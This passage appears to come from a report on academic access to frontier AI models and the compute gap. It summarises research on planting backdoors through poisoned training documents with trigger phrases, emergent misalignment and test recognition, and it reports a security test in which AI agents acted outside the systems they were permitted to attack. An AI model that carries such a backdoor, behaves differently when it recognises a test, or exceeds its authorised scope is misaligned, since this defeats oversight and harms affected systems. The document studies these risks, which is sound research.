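| Weights | Company staff | Anyone |
| Training data | Company staff | Usually only the developer |
| Logs of real use | The company, and business customers for their own products | Whoever runs the service |

### Testing agreements with governments

US CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, tests models under agreements with their developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* said the institute would receive major new models before and after their release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. The older partnerships continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps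 up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May agreements let US CAISI evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do other research with the companies. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so testers can measure what a model can do, including things it would normally refuse. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May, US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

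The announcement doesn't give a minimum testing period. It also doesn't mention access to activations or training data, or say who decides what US CAISI may publish.

US CAISI's tests are about national security. A model without safeguards is useful for measuring how much it could help a hacker or a weapons maker, but US CAISI has little reason to spend its limited time before a release testing models on drug doses. Government access therefore fills only some of the gaps in what universities can study.

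UK AISI has published less about its terms. It tells job applicants that staff have "priority access to top models", and it has signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind, according to its website. OpenAI (2026) gives a more specific example in its account of a British security test that went wrong in July. UK AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally screen GPT-5.6 Sol for cyberattacks, and had given the test agents live internet access. After agents acted outside the systems they were allowed to attack, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests for such settings. Government testers may have to justify these requests in more detail in future.

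The deepest outside access that Brundage and colleagues knew of in January was still through an interface. Across the pilots with the two government institutes and the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, companies provided the models' written reasoning, versions without refusal training, some internal documents, one staff interview, and private assurances about specific claims. For instance, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's own results. That assurance is useful if true, but METR could not examine those results to confirm it.

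Testers are also short of time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, as Charnock and colleagues report. In a week, a team can run its existing tests but can rarely build new ones for what is new about the model. The company may also change the model between testing and release.

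Outside testing has sometimes lasted longer. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists about two and a half months of outside testing before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The list is probably unrepresentative, because companies gave no dates for many other models. Also, a tester who received a model seven days before its launch may not have had all seven days to work on it.

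More is public about private evaluators' contracts, because OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts. These evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. They may use their work for non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval for any publication. The contract terms and the outputs of unreleased models count as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

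Another excerpt, which seems to come from an agreement for individual researchers, is less restrictive because it exempts results obtained on publicly released versions from the confidentiality rules. A researcher who found a flaw before release could test the public version for it and publish that result if the flaw was still there. OpenAI lists its work with UK AISI and US CAISI separately, so the governments' terms may differ from both excerpts.

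### What an ordinary grant provides

A grant from a government institute does not include the institute's own access to frontier models. The AI Security Institute lists cloud computing and API credits among the benefits for Alignment Project grantees, but not access to unreleased models.

Most other grantees have to buy access or ask a company for it. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months, to researchers at universities, other research organisations and non-profits in countries where it sells its API. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* limits the credits to publicly available models and refers applicants to a separate policy on publication. OpenAI reviews applications every three months, and successful applicants then wait another four to six weeks. Someone who just misses a deadline could wait four and a half months, by which time the model they planned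 to study may have a successor.

A grant of $1,000 in credits covers many short questions with short answers, but few long agent runs. One long run on UK AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so the grant would cover eleven. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers who change university can't take their credits with them and must apply again.

Anthropic has a similar scheme, the External Researcher Access Program, which gives free API credits for research on safety and alignment. It also excludes non-public and experimental models. The program seems to be still running, since Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API?* directed alignment researchers to it in September 2026.

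Companies give more support to scientists who use their models than to scientists who study them. Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*, while the limit in OpenAI's programme for research on responsible AI is $1,000. OpenAI is also giving 100,000 academics free access to ChatGPT, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* lists fields including biology, physics and computer science, so some people who study AI reliability will qualify, but they will get the public product without access to the model's internals.

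Some universities buy access centrally. The University of Oxford offers researchers up to $50 of OpenAI usage over six months to try out an idea, according to its *API access* page. After that, their project has to pay.

A few outside researchers work directly with a company. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to use the company's next frontier models before release. Anthropic's fellowship has taken more than 200 people since early 2025, and over 65 per cent of them have published work from it, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. Fellows have a mentor at the company and work on questions that Anthropic considers a priority. The fellowship is a good way for a young researcher to learn the field, but it doesn't help a publicly funded professor whose question falls outside those priorities.

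### Open-weight models as a substitute

A grantee can get almost everything in the table from an open-weight model, except the training data and the logs. How well it substitutes for the closed models that most people use depends partly on how far behind them it is.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need a decade of experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

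UK AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier for cyber skills even at release. The headline range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this longer task.

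The institute warned against applying its figures to other abilities. It also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. But the open models had only caught up with closed ones from February or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had recorded, and the July results can't be used to predict how soon an open model will match those two. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data on a broader range of tasks, gives a similar gap of four to eight months.

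Researchers are further behind than these figures suggest, because the figures measure the time between public releases and companies have their models for some time before releasing them. The gap also grows while the research is under way. A doctoral student who spends a year on the internals of GLM-5.2 will publish results about a model that was four months behind the frontier when the work began and more than a year behind when it ended. This delay matters much more for results about a particular safeguard than for results about how language models work in general.

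### Why a similar score doesn't mean similar internals

A benchmark score counts the tasks a model completed. Two models that each solve 35 of 70 tasks have the same score even if they solve entirely different tasks. If they solve the same tasks, one may have memorised a technique from its training data while the other works it out, so they could behave very differently when a task changes slightly.

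Internal measurements are even more specific to one model. The "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found is a particular pattern in GPT-4o's internal values. GLM-5.2 has different layers and training, so the same pattern would mean nothing in it. A researcher could search GLM-5.2 for a feature that does the same job, and might well find one, but would have to start from scratch.

The behaviours that matter most for reliability also depend heavily on the last stages of training, in which each company teaches its model when to refuse, how to treat the user and how to express doubt. A cyber score measures little of this. In UK AISI's tests, for example, the open models hardly refused anything, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro did refuse, it complied after the testers asked a few more times. A closed model with the same cyber score might not give in as easily or flatter users as much.

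A result is more credible for closed models when it also appears in several open models from different developers. For example, researchers found emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in open-weight models of several sizes. Confirming a claim about a closed model's internals still requires access to them, which in practice only the company has.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Permission to inspect a large open model is of little use to a group that can't run it. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes of memory, far more than a typical university workstation has.

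The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is the main American attempt to solve this with public money. NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for it. A team led by the computer scientist David Bau builds the service, which is free to use. According to NDIF, the computing capacity comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois.

Bau's group describes how the service works in *NNsight and NDIF* (2025). Researchers write an experiment on their own computer with NNsight, a free extension of PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. The code specifies which internal numbers to read or change, and at which point in the model's calculation. NNsight first turns the code into a graph of operations, then sends the graph to NDIF, where a copy of the model is already loaded. The server runs the model, carries out the requested operations along the way and sends back the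 results. Several groups can share one copy of the model because each group's experiment is separate from the model.

In the drug dose example, a researcher could give Llama two questions that differ only in whether the patient is a child or an adult. They would record the model's internal state at one layer during the child question, insert it into the run for the adult question, and check whether the recommended dose changes. If it does, that layer carries information about age that the model uses in its answer. Repeating this for every layer would show where the information matters. The researcher couldn't do this with an ordinary API, which returns only text.

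NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* features Llama 3.1 405B alongside much smaller models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and an image generator. Users can also deploy other models on demand, including checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Checkpoints help researchers study how a failure develops, but companies rarely release them for their best models.

NDIF's most prominent model is now more than two years old, so anyone who wants results on a model closer to GLM-5.2 has to get one running first. NDIF also can't give researchers access to closed models. Its technique could still be useful for studying them, because it separates the experiment from the computer that holds the weights. In principle, Anthropic or OpenAI could run approved experiments on its own servers and return only the results. The obstacle would be deciding which experiments to approve,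 since someone who can read enough of a model's internal values may be able to reconstruct parts of it.

### Bans, silent changes and retired models

Safety research can look just like abuse. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent has to try to persuade it to, and the company's monitoring may respond as it would to anyone else. OpenAI says it supports responsible safety research, but it holds participants in its access programme to the same usage policies as other customers. Researchers who think OpenAI has suspended them by mistake can appeal through its help centre, like any other user. A doctoral student whose account is suspended halfway through an experiment could lose months of work.

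Special permission doesn't always solve this. Brundage and colleagues give the example of testing a company's defences across its whole platform. An attacker may split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and send them from several accounts. To test whether the company's monitoring would catch this, researchers have to do the same from accounts that aren't exempt from monitoring, which breaks the terms of use.

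Even researchers in good standing can't be sure they are studying the same model from one day to the next. Brundage and colleagues list providers that update a model during an evaluation, or switch to a weaker or compressed version when their servers are busy, without telling anyone. Some bugs appear only after hours of testing. Companies also often decline to promise that they won't train on an evaluator's questions, and training on a test makes a model's later scores on it unreliable. OpenAI offers selected partners who do assessments an arrangement under which it retains none of their data.

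Later, the company may retire the model. Suppose one group reports that a model recommends the wrong dose in 4 per cent of cases. A year later, a second group gets 2 per cent, but it has to use the model's successor because the original is no longer available. The newer model may be better, or the first group may have made a mistake, and nobody can find out which. Open weights avoid this problem because the provider can't alter or withdraw a copy that a university has already downloaded. A company could also solve it by keeping old versions available to researchers. That would take money and engineers' time, but it would raise fewer security concerns than most other requests for access because the public has already used the model.

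### Safe harbours for researchers

In 2024 Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and colleagues asked AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. An independent body such as a university could vouch for people or review appeals, so that companies would not decide alone who counts as a researcher.

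Criminals can also claim to be doing research. Vetting by universities would reduce that risk, but it would favour people at established institutions over independent researchers, who also find serious flaws. A company can waive only its own legal claims, so if a test damages someone else's system, the owner can still sue and a prosecutor can bring charges.

Brundage and colleagues want both developers and policymakers to create safe harbours that apply only to testers who follow established good practice and that leave no gap in liability. The good-practice condition looks essential after the security tests that reached real systems this summer. Without it, a law that protected careless testers could leave their victims with nobody to sue.

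Protection from bans would help with black-box research, but it would not give researchers access to models' internals. Charnock and colleagues expect companies to raise security concerns about that access: evaluators might leak a method for getting past a model's safeguards, use an unrestricted version for an attack, or carry one company's know-how to a competitor. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing security measures from other industries, including accounts that expire, records of everything a visitor opens, and rooms where evaluators read documents on site. They think these measures can probably make the risks manageable.

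This seems right for reading activations through an interface, where the company can limit and record each request, but it is less convincing for tests of safeguards. A tester who finds a reliable way to make a model explain a nerve agent will still know it after the account expires, so the company has to trust the tester or fix the flaw.

### Opening the logs

Strauss and colleagues want companies to give researchers structured access to the records of real use that their monitoring systems already collect: conversation logs, traces of the steps a system took, and business metrics. Outsiders currently rely on scattered incident databases, old or heavily aggregated chat collections, and their own tests of public products. Strauss and colleagues argue that a standard interface for researchers is increasingly practical because developers already use common tools, such as OpenTelemetry, to record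 what their AI applications do.

Access to data on user conversations could come in tiers. Any qualified researcher might see monthly counts, such as how many conversations concerned drug doses and how many users came back to report a problem. A smaller number of vetted groups could send the company an analysis to run on its own servers and receive only totals. Only a few people, working in a secure room, would read redacted transcripts. OpenAI already uses models to sort through past conversations for failures, so the second tier would mostly let outside researchers choose what to look for.

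Privacy is the hardest objection to answer. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and removing names often isn't enough to hide who they are. Few of them expected a university to read what they wrote. Totals are much safer if the company withholds very small counts, but they are less informative. The ChatGPT user who waited hours for work that the chatbot couldn't do in the background would probably have been counted only under a category like "user dissatisfied". Companies can also object that logs reveal their hidden instructions and most-used features, which competitors would like to know about.

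Logs could also be used as evidence in court. If they show that a company's chatbot gave thousands of people a wrong dose, some of those people may sue. Strauss and colleagues therefore think that access designed for researchers will probably need a liability safe harbour. It would have to protect the company, whereas Longpre's protects the researcher from the company. This is harder to defend, because a broad version could stop injured patients from using the evidence that researchers had uncovered. A narrower rule might protect a company from penalties for sharing its logs but leave it liable for the harm, though the company would then have less reason to share them.

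Even if developers opened their logs to researchers, much of what happens through the API would be missing. Strauss and colleagues observed in 2025 that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing individual users, covered people who used Anthropic's app but not those who reached Claude through another business's product. A public hospital that builds a dosing assistant on a commercial model can keep its own records of the assistant's answers to patients. With the patients' consent, it could compare those answers with what later happened to the patients, which the model's developer usually can't do.

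## When does the compute gap make academic results less relevant?

A hospital needs very little computing power to compare a chatbot's advice with what later happened to its patients. Finding out which part of the model's training caused bad advice takes far more, because researchers may have to train the model several times on different data. A lack of computing power is therefore a separate problem from a lack of permission to use or inspect models. Even if a company published everything about its best model, universities still couldn't afford to train another like it.

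Many academic results are just as relevant despite the compute gap. Others may hold only for models of the size the researchers could afford, and it takes some care to tell the two apart.

### What academics have to work with

Most AI research runs on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academics at 35 institutions which GPUs they could use for a single project. A typical respondent could use four for a few days at a time, and some could use four for weeks. Most could not get more quickly, since 85 per cent had no budget for renting cloud machines. For 41 per cent, the institution's machines could not work together on one job, which rules out training large models. Some waited two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines.

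The team found respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so the sample is not representative. Respondents' computing resources varied enormously. One professor at an American liberal arts college had four GPUs in a desktop computer and no cluster. A Swiss respondent expected Switzerland's universities to share 10,000 H100s, then Nvidia's newest chip for data centres.

The more recent survey by Hao and colleagues found the same number, a median of four GPUs among accepted papers on large general-purpose models. The mean was 46, so a few papers must have used far more. Surprisingly, the number of GPUs did not differ clearly between university and company papers. Companies had an advantage only at the top end, when the team measured the hardware's total speed instead of counting chips.

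I would not rely too heavily on that similarity, because only about one paper in six gives the number of GPUs used. Where the team could check a paper against its first author's own account, 46 per cent of those authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, often for experiments that they later left out.

Older data also suggest that the gap is mostly at the top. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined 650 notable models and called a model large if its compute was in the top quarter for its time. University labs built about 65 per cent of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. In papers from a leading 2021 conference, teams with company authors reported hardware five times as powerful on average, but only around 30 per cent of those teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics.

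An ordinary company researcher and an ordinary academic may do quite similar experiments on similar machines, but the company researcher has colleagues who can repeat the experiment at a thousand times the scale.

### Public and donated supply

The main American attempt to narrow the gap is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers time on government and company machines. It began as a pilot in 2024. Thirteen federal agencies and 28 private contributors take part, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, put the number of users in its first two and a half years at about 900 research teams and educators.

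Reliability is one of many subjects that NAIRR supports. The projects that NSF chose to describe include identifying crop pests, planning cancer treatment and untying simulated knots. Two are more closely related to reliability. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code in their output. The National Deep Inference Fabric, the service for studying the internals of open models, also uses NAIRR.

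In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre is now working out how a permanent version of NAIRR will run. A month earlier, the NSF announced a separate $100 million programme of state and regional hubs that will offer compute, data and training. The hubs are for AI-assisted science in all fields, so researchers studying backdoors will compete for computing time with chemists and astronomers.

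Shared machines also tend to serve the universities that already have the most resources. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities were about 71 per cent of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. The NSF award that funds ACCESS, the programme that allocates much of this time, is due to end in 2027.

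Britain has concentrated its public compute in fewer places. Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer in Bristol that came fully into service in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each with a GPU comparable to an H100. In October 2026, Nvidia promised British safety researchers compute worth $250 million over five years. The pledge focuses on the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026).

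Nvidia's pledge is a company donation and counts as public supply only because of who will use it. The researchers will get computing capacity from British cloud providers, not grant money, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Carrillo (2026) names three beneficiaries in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*: Imperial College London and two new research labs, one of them founded by Imperial, Oxford and UCL. When Nvidia announced the pledge, it had not said how the labs would divide the compute, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026).

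If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent (an assumed price), $50 million a year pays for about 2,850 GPUs running day and night, roughly half as many as Isambard-AI has. All of the money is for safety and security research, which makes it a very large gift for such a small field. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses from a non-profit that tracks the growth of AI. At that rate, the company spends $50 million in about eleven hours.

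The table compares how many chips different groups can use. The company figures are estimates for the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| User | GPUs | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Typical academic project, 2024 | 4, mostly older than the H100 | |
| Four eight-GPU machines | 32 | |
| Isambard-AI, the whole machine | 5,448 | |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |
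| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |

A company's safety researchers get only a small part of its compute. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers, and safety teams had to share the other half with everyone building the next model. Gan (2026) models this competition in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, in which more safety research leaves less compute for serving customers or advancing the company's models.

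Gan assumes as a baseline that safety gets 5 per cent of a company's compute, which is useful for a rough comparison. Five per cent of Anthropic's estimated total would be about 60,000 H100s, or eleven Isambard-AIs. Even 1 per cent would be two Isambard-AIs. For academics, the one advantage of a small public allocation is that a surge in customer demand for chatbots can't shrink it.

### One month on 32 GPUs

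If a university group wins a generous allocation of four machines with eight H100s each for 30 days, it gets 32 × 24 × 30 = 23,040 GPU-hours.

The usual measure of the work in a training run is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. An H100 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ of these a second at the precision common in training, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second is a good result. The allocation then provides

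23,040 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

To find out how large a model this could train, researchers use the rule *C* = 6*ND*, where *C* is the compute, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. A well-known 2022 study from DeepMind found that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Putting *D* = 20*N* into the rule gives *C* = 120*N*², so

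*N* = √(3.3 × 10²² / 120) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰.

The group could train a model with about 17 billion parameters on roughly 330 billion tokens. By the same rule, that would take about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

This assumes that nothing goes wrong and that the group's software is well tuned. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training a one-billion-parameter model on four GPUs would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days with the best combination of known efficiency methods. Tuning made training 4.3 times faster on average across the models they tried. Without that speedup, the group would end up with a model of about 8 billion parameters.

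The group would also have just one model, but to learn whether a change in the training data makes a model less reliable, it has to train one model with the change and one without, and preferably repeat both. If it splits its allocation into ten runs, each model can have only about 5 billion parameters.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 15,000 times the allocation. Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to match that run, even if it did nothing else.

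The ratio is probably higher for a late-2026 model, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025. Companies rarely publish these numbers, but *My picture of the present in AI* roughly estimates 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos, which would make the ratio 30,000. The estimate assumes that a company devotes 300 megawatts of chips to one run for three months and gets 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed academic allocation shrinks by about four fifths each year relative to that compute.

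The ratio overstates academics' disadvantage because they seldom need to train models at that scale. Studying reliability doesn't require retraining Grok 4. Even companies learn mostly from smaller runs. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its products.

Running a model also takes much less compute than training it. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The allocation that can train only a 17-billion-parameter model could therefore run Llama 3.1 405B on up to 40 billion tokens, or 20 million conversations of 2,000 tokens each. The real number would be well below that, because GPUs work less efficiently when a model is generating text than when it is reading it, but most experiments need far fewer than 20 million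 conversations.

### Which answers depend on scale?

It helps to ask what would happen to a result if the model were 15,000 times more expensive.

| Question | Does the answer depend on scale? | What outsiders need |
|---|---|---|
| Does conformal prediction reach its stated accuracy if its assumptions hold? | No | A proof |
| Can narrow bad training make a model misbehave more broadly? | Whether it can happen: no. How strongly: yes | Further training of one open model |
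| How many poisoned documents create a backdoor? | Possibly | Many models of different sizes, trained from scratch |
| Does a model behave better when it recognises a test? | Yes, since weak models seldom recognise one | The means to run a strong model |
| Which part of its training made Claude Mythos 5 reckless? | Yes | The developer's data, software and compute |

The compute gap affects theorems least. The proof behind conformal prediction doesn't depend on the model's size, so a result from a laptop also applies to GPT-6.2 Astra. Demonstrations that a failure is possible also stay fairly relevant to larger models, because one example is enough to refute a claim that the failure can't happen. They are much weaker evidence of how often it will happen in the next model.

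Small models may not recognise tests at all, so a group studying test recognition needs a strong model. It doesn't need to train one, so access is usually a bigger obstacle than compute. For the question about Mythos 5, outsiders lack both access and compute, though even Anthropic could not answer it.

Most published work falls in the categories that use fewer GPUs. Of the papers that Hao and colleagues classified, about 49 per cent dealt with running models and 36 per cent with adapting pretrained ones. Only 13 per cent dealt with training from scratch, and these used significantly more GPUs.

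I think these counts understate the effect of the compute gap, because they leave out the experiments that nobody attempted. Most of the academics in the 2024 survey said they would run more compute-intensive experiments if they had the hardware. Besiroglu and colleagues found that purely academic teams wrote a smaller share of the papers in fields whose abstracts used more compute-related terms, as one would expect if researchers choose questions to fit their equipment.

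Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of what the field loses when universities lack compute. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Researchers credited much of its success to a particular training objective, but controlled experiments later showed that they had given the objective too much credit. Khandelwal and colleagues put the delay at three years and suggest that universities are the ideal place for such checks. Researchers at Google ran these experiments, however, which supports the paper's argument about who can afford them.

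### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could plant documents there that teach a model a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, for example 0.1 per cent. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, large models are safer than small ones, because they train on so much text that the attacker would have to plant an enormous number of documents to reach even a small percentage.

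*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team included people from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger phrase and sensible text otherwise.

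The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. Under the old assumption of 0.1 per cent, an attacker would have needed around 155,000 documents to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

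Nobody could have discovered this with one model and one dataset, because 250 documents would always be 0.0035 per cent of the training data. To separate the effect of the number from that of the percentage, Souly and colleagues had to vary the amount of clean text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

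The 72 runs took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6*ND* rule, or between seven and eight of the monthly allocations described above. The nine runs with the largest model used nearly three quarters of that. A university group with two allocations could have trained all the models up to 7 billion parameters and would presumably have seen the same pattern over a narrower range. The full experiment was just beyond an ordinary academic group's reach but well within a national programme's, which makes me more optimistic about public compute than the 15,000-fold ratio does.

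The result's implications for frontier models are less certain. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant as compute rose about 470-fold from the smallest standard run to the largest. Compute rises by another factor of about 25,000 from the 13-billion-parameter model to Grok 4. The number of documents might stay constant over that range too, but the experiment can't establish that it does.

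The attack was also simple. The team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training, but a real attacker would probably want something more useful. In a related experiment, they trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text, but they could not explain why.

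Another part of the study needed much less compute. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. They repeated some of these experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. A university group could have done all of this with the four GPUs that most such groups have. But results about fine-tuning alone would not have shown whether strangers can poison a model through the web, which is the more worrying possibility.

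### A trend that continued and one that reversed

Companies sometimes find out whether a small-model result holds at scale, because they eventually train the large model. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes one result that held and one that did not.

The trend that continued is in a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token and falls smoothly as training compute rises. OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. That compute gap is nearly as large as the one between the worked allocation and Grok 4, so extrapolating this far is at least sometimes possible.

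The other trend came from a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. One task asked whether someone had been right to take a bet, given the odds and the result. Accepting a 95 per cent chance of losing $500 for a 5 per cent chance of winning $10 is a bad bet, even if the person wins. Models tended to judge by the result, and larger models did so more, until GPT-4 reversed the trend and answered correctly. A careful academic who had tested every model up to GPT-3.5 would have concluded that scale made this error worse, and GPT-4 would have contradicted that conclusion within months.

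Most questions about reliability resemble the bet more than the loss curve. Loss is an average over billions of predictions, so sudden changes in particular abilities mostly don't show up in it. Deceiving a user and noticing a test are specific behaviours, and they can change abruptly when a model gains a new ability. So I would trust a small-model result about a specific failure only if it came with results from several model sizes, or with an explanation of the cause that doesn't depend on the model being small.

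One way around the problem that takes less compute is to start with a failure already seen in a large model and look for the smallest model that shares it. Researchers did roughly this when they reproduced emergent misalignment, first seen in larger models such as GPT-4o, in a model small enough to run on a single ordinary GPU. Researchers can run hundreds of quick experiments on the small model and then test only the most promising explanation on a large one. This method doesn't help find failures that no one has noticed yet.

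### Paying for AI to do the research

Until recently, academics needed compute mainly to train and run the models they were studying. Now they may also need it to run AI models that do the research, and having less compute than companies for this purpose could matter more.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures meant to resist forgery by quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had examined the scheme for two years without finding the attack. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

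HAWK is cryptography, not AI, but companies already use models in a similar way to study alignment, as in the study of Claude-based automated researchers. For a company, $100,000 is a minor expense, but it is a tenth of the average award under the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, and those awards have to last three or four years. The $1,000 in credits that OpenAI offers to academic researchers would have lasted 36 minutes at the rate the $100,000 was spent.

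However, prices are falling quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If the cost of the HAWK attack fell at the same rate, it would be about $7,700 after one year and less than $600 after two.

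The cost may not follow that path. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that the analysis tracks the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, not the average price of using AI. The rate of decline also varies widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates in which the cost fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only threefold on another. At the slower rate, the attack would still cost about $31,000 a year later. At the other extreme, Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a science exam fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents, which is far faster than their own average.

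Company researchers are meanwhile using the savings to do more. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about once a month. Six months at that pace would be a 64-fold increase, while the price of a given AI ability would fall less than fourfold. That growth can't continue for long, but it means an academic with a fixed budget can get steadily more out of AI and still fall further behind.

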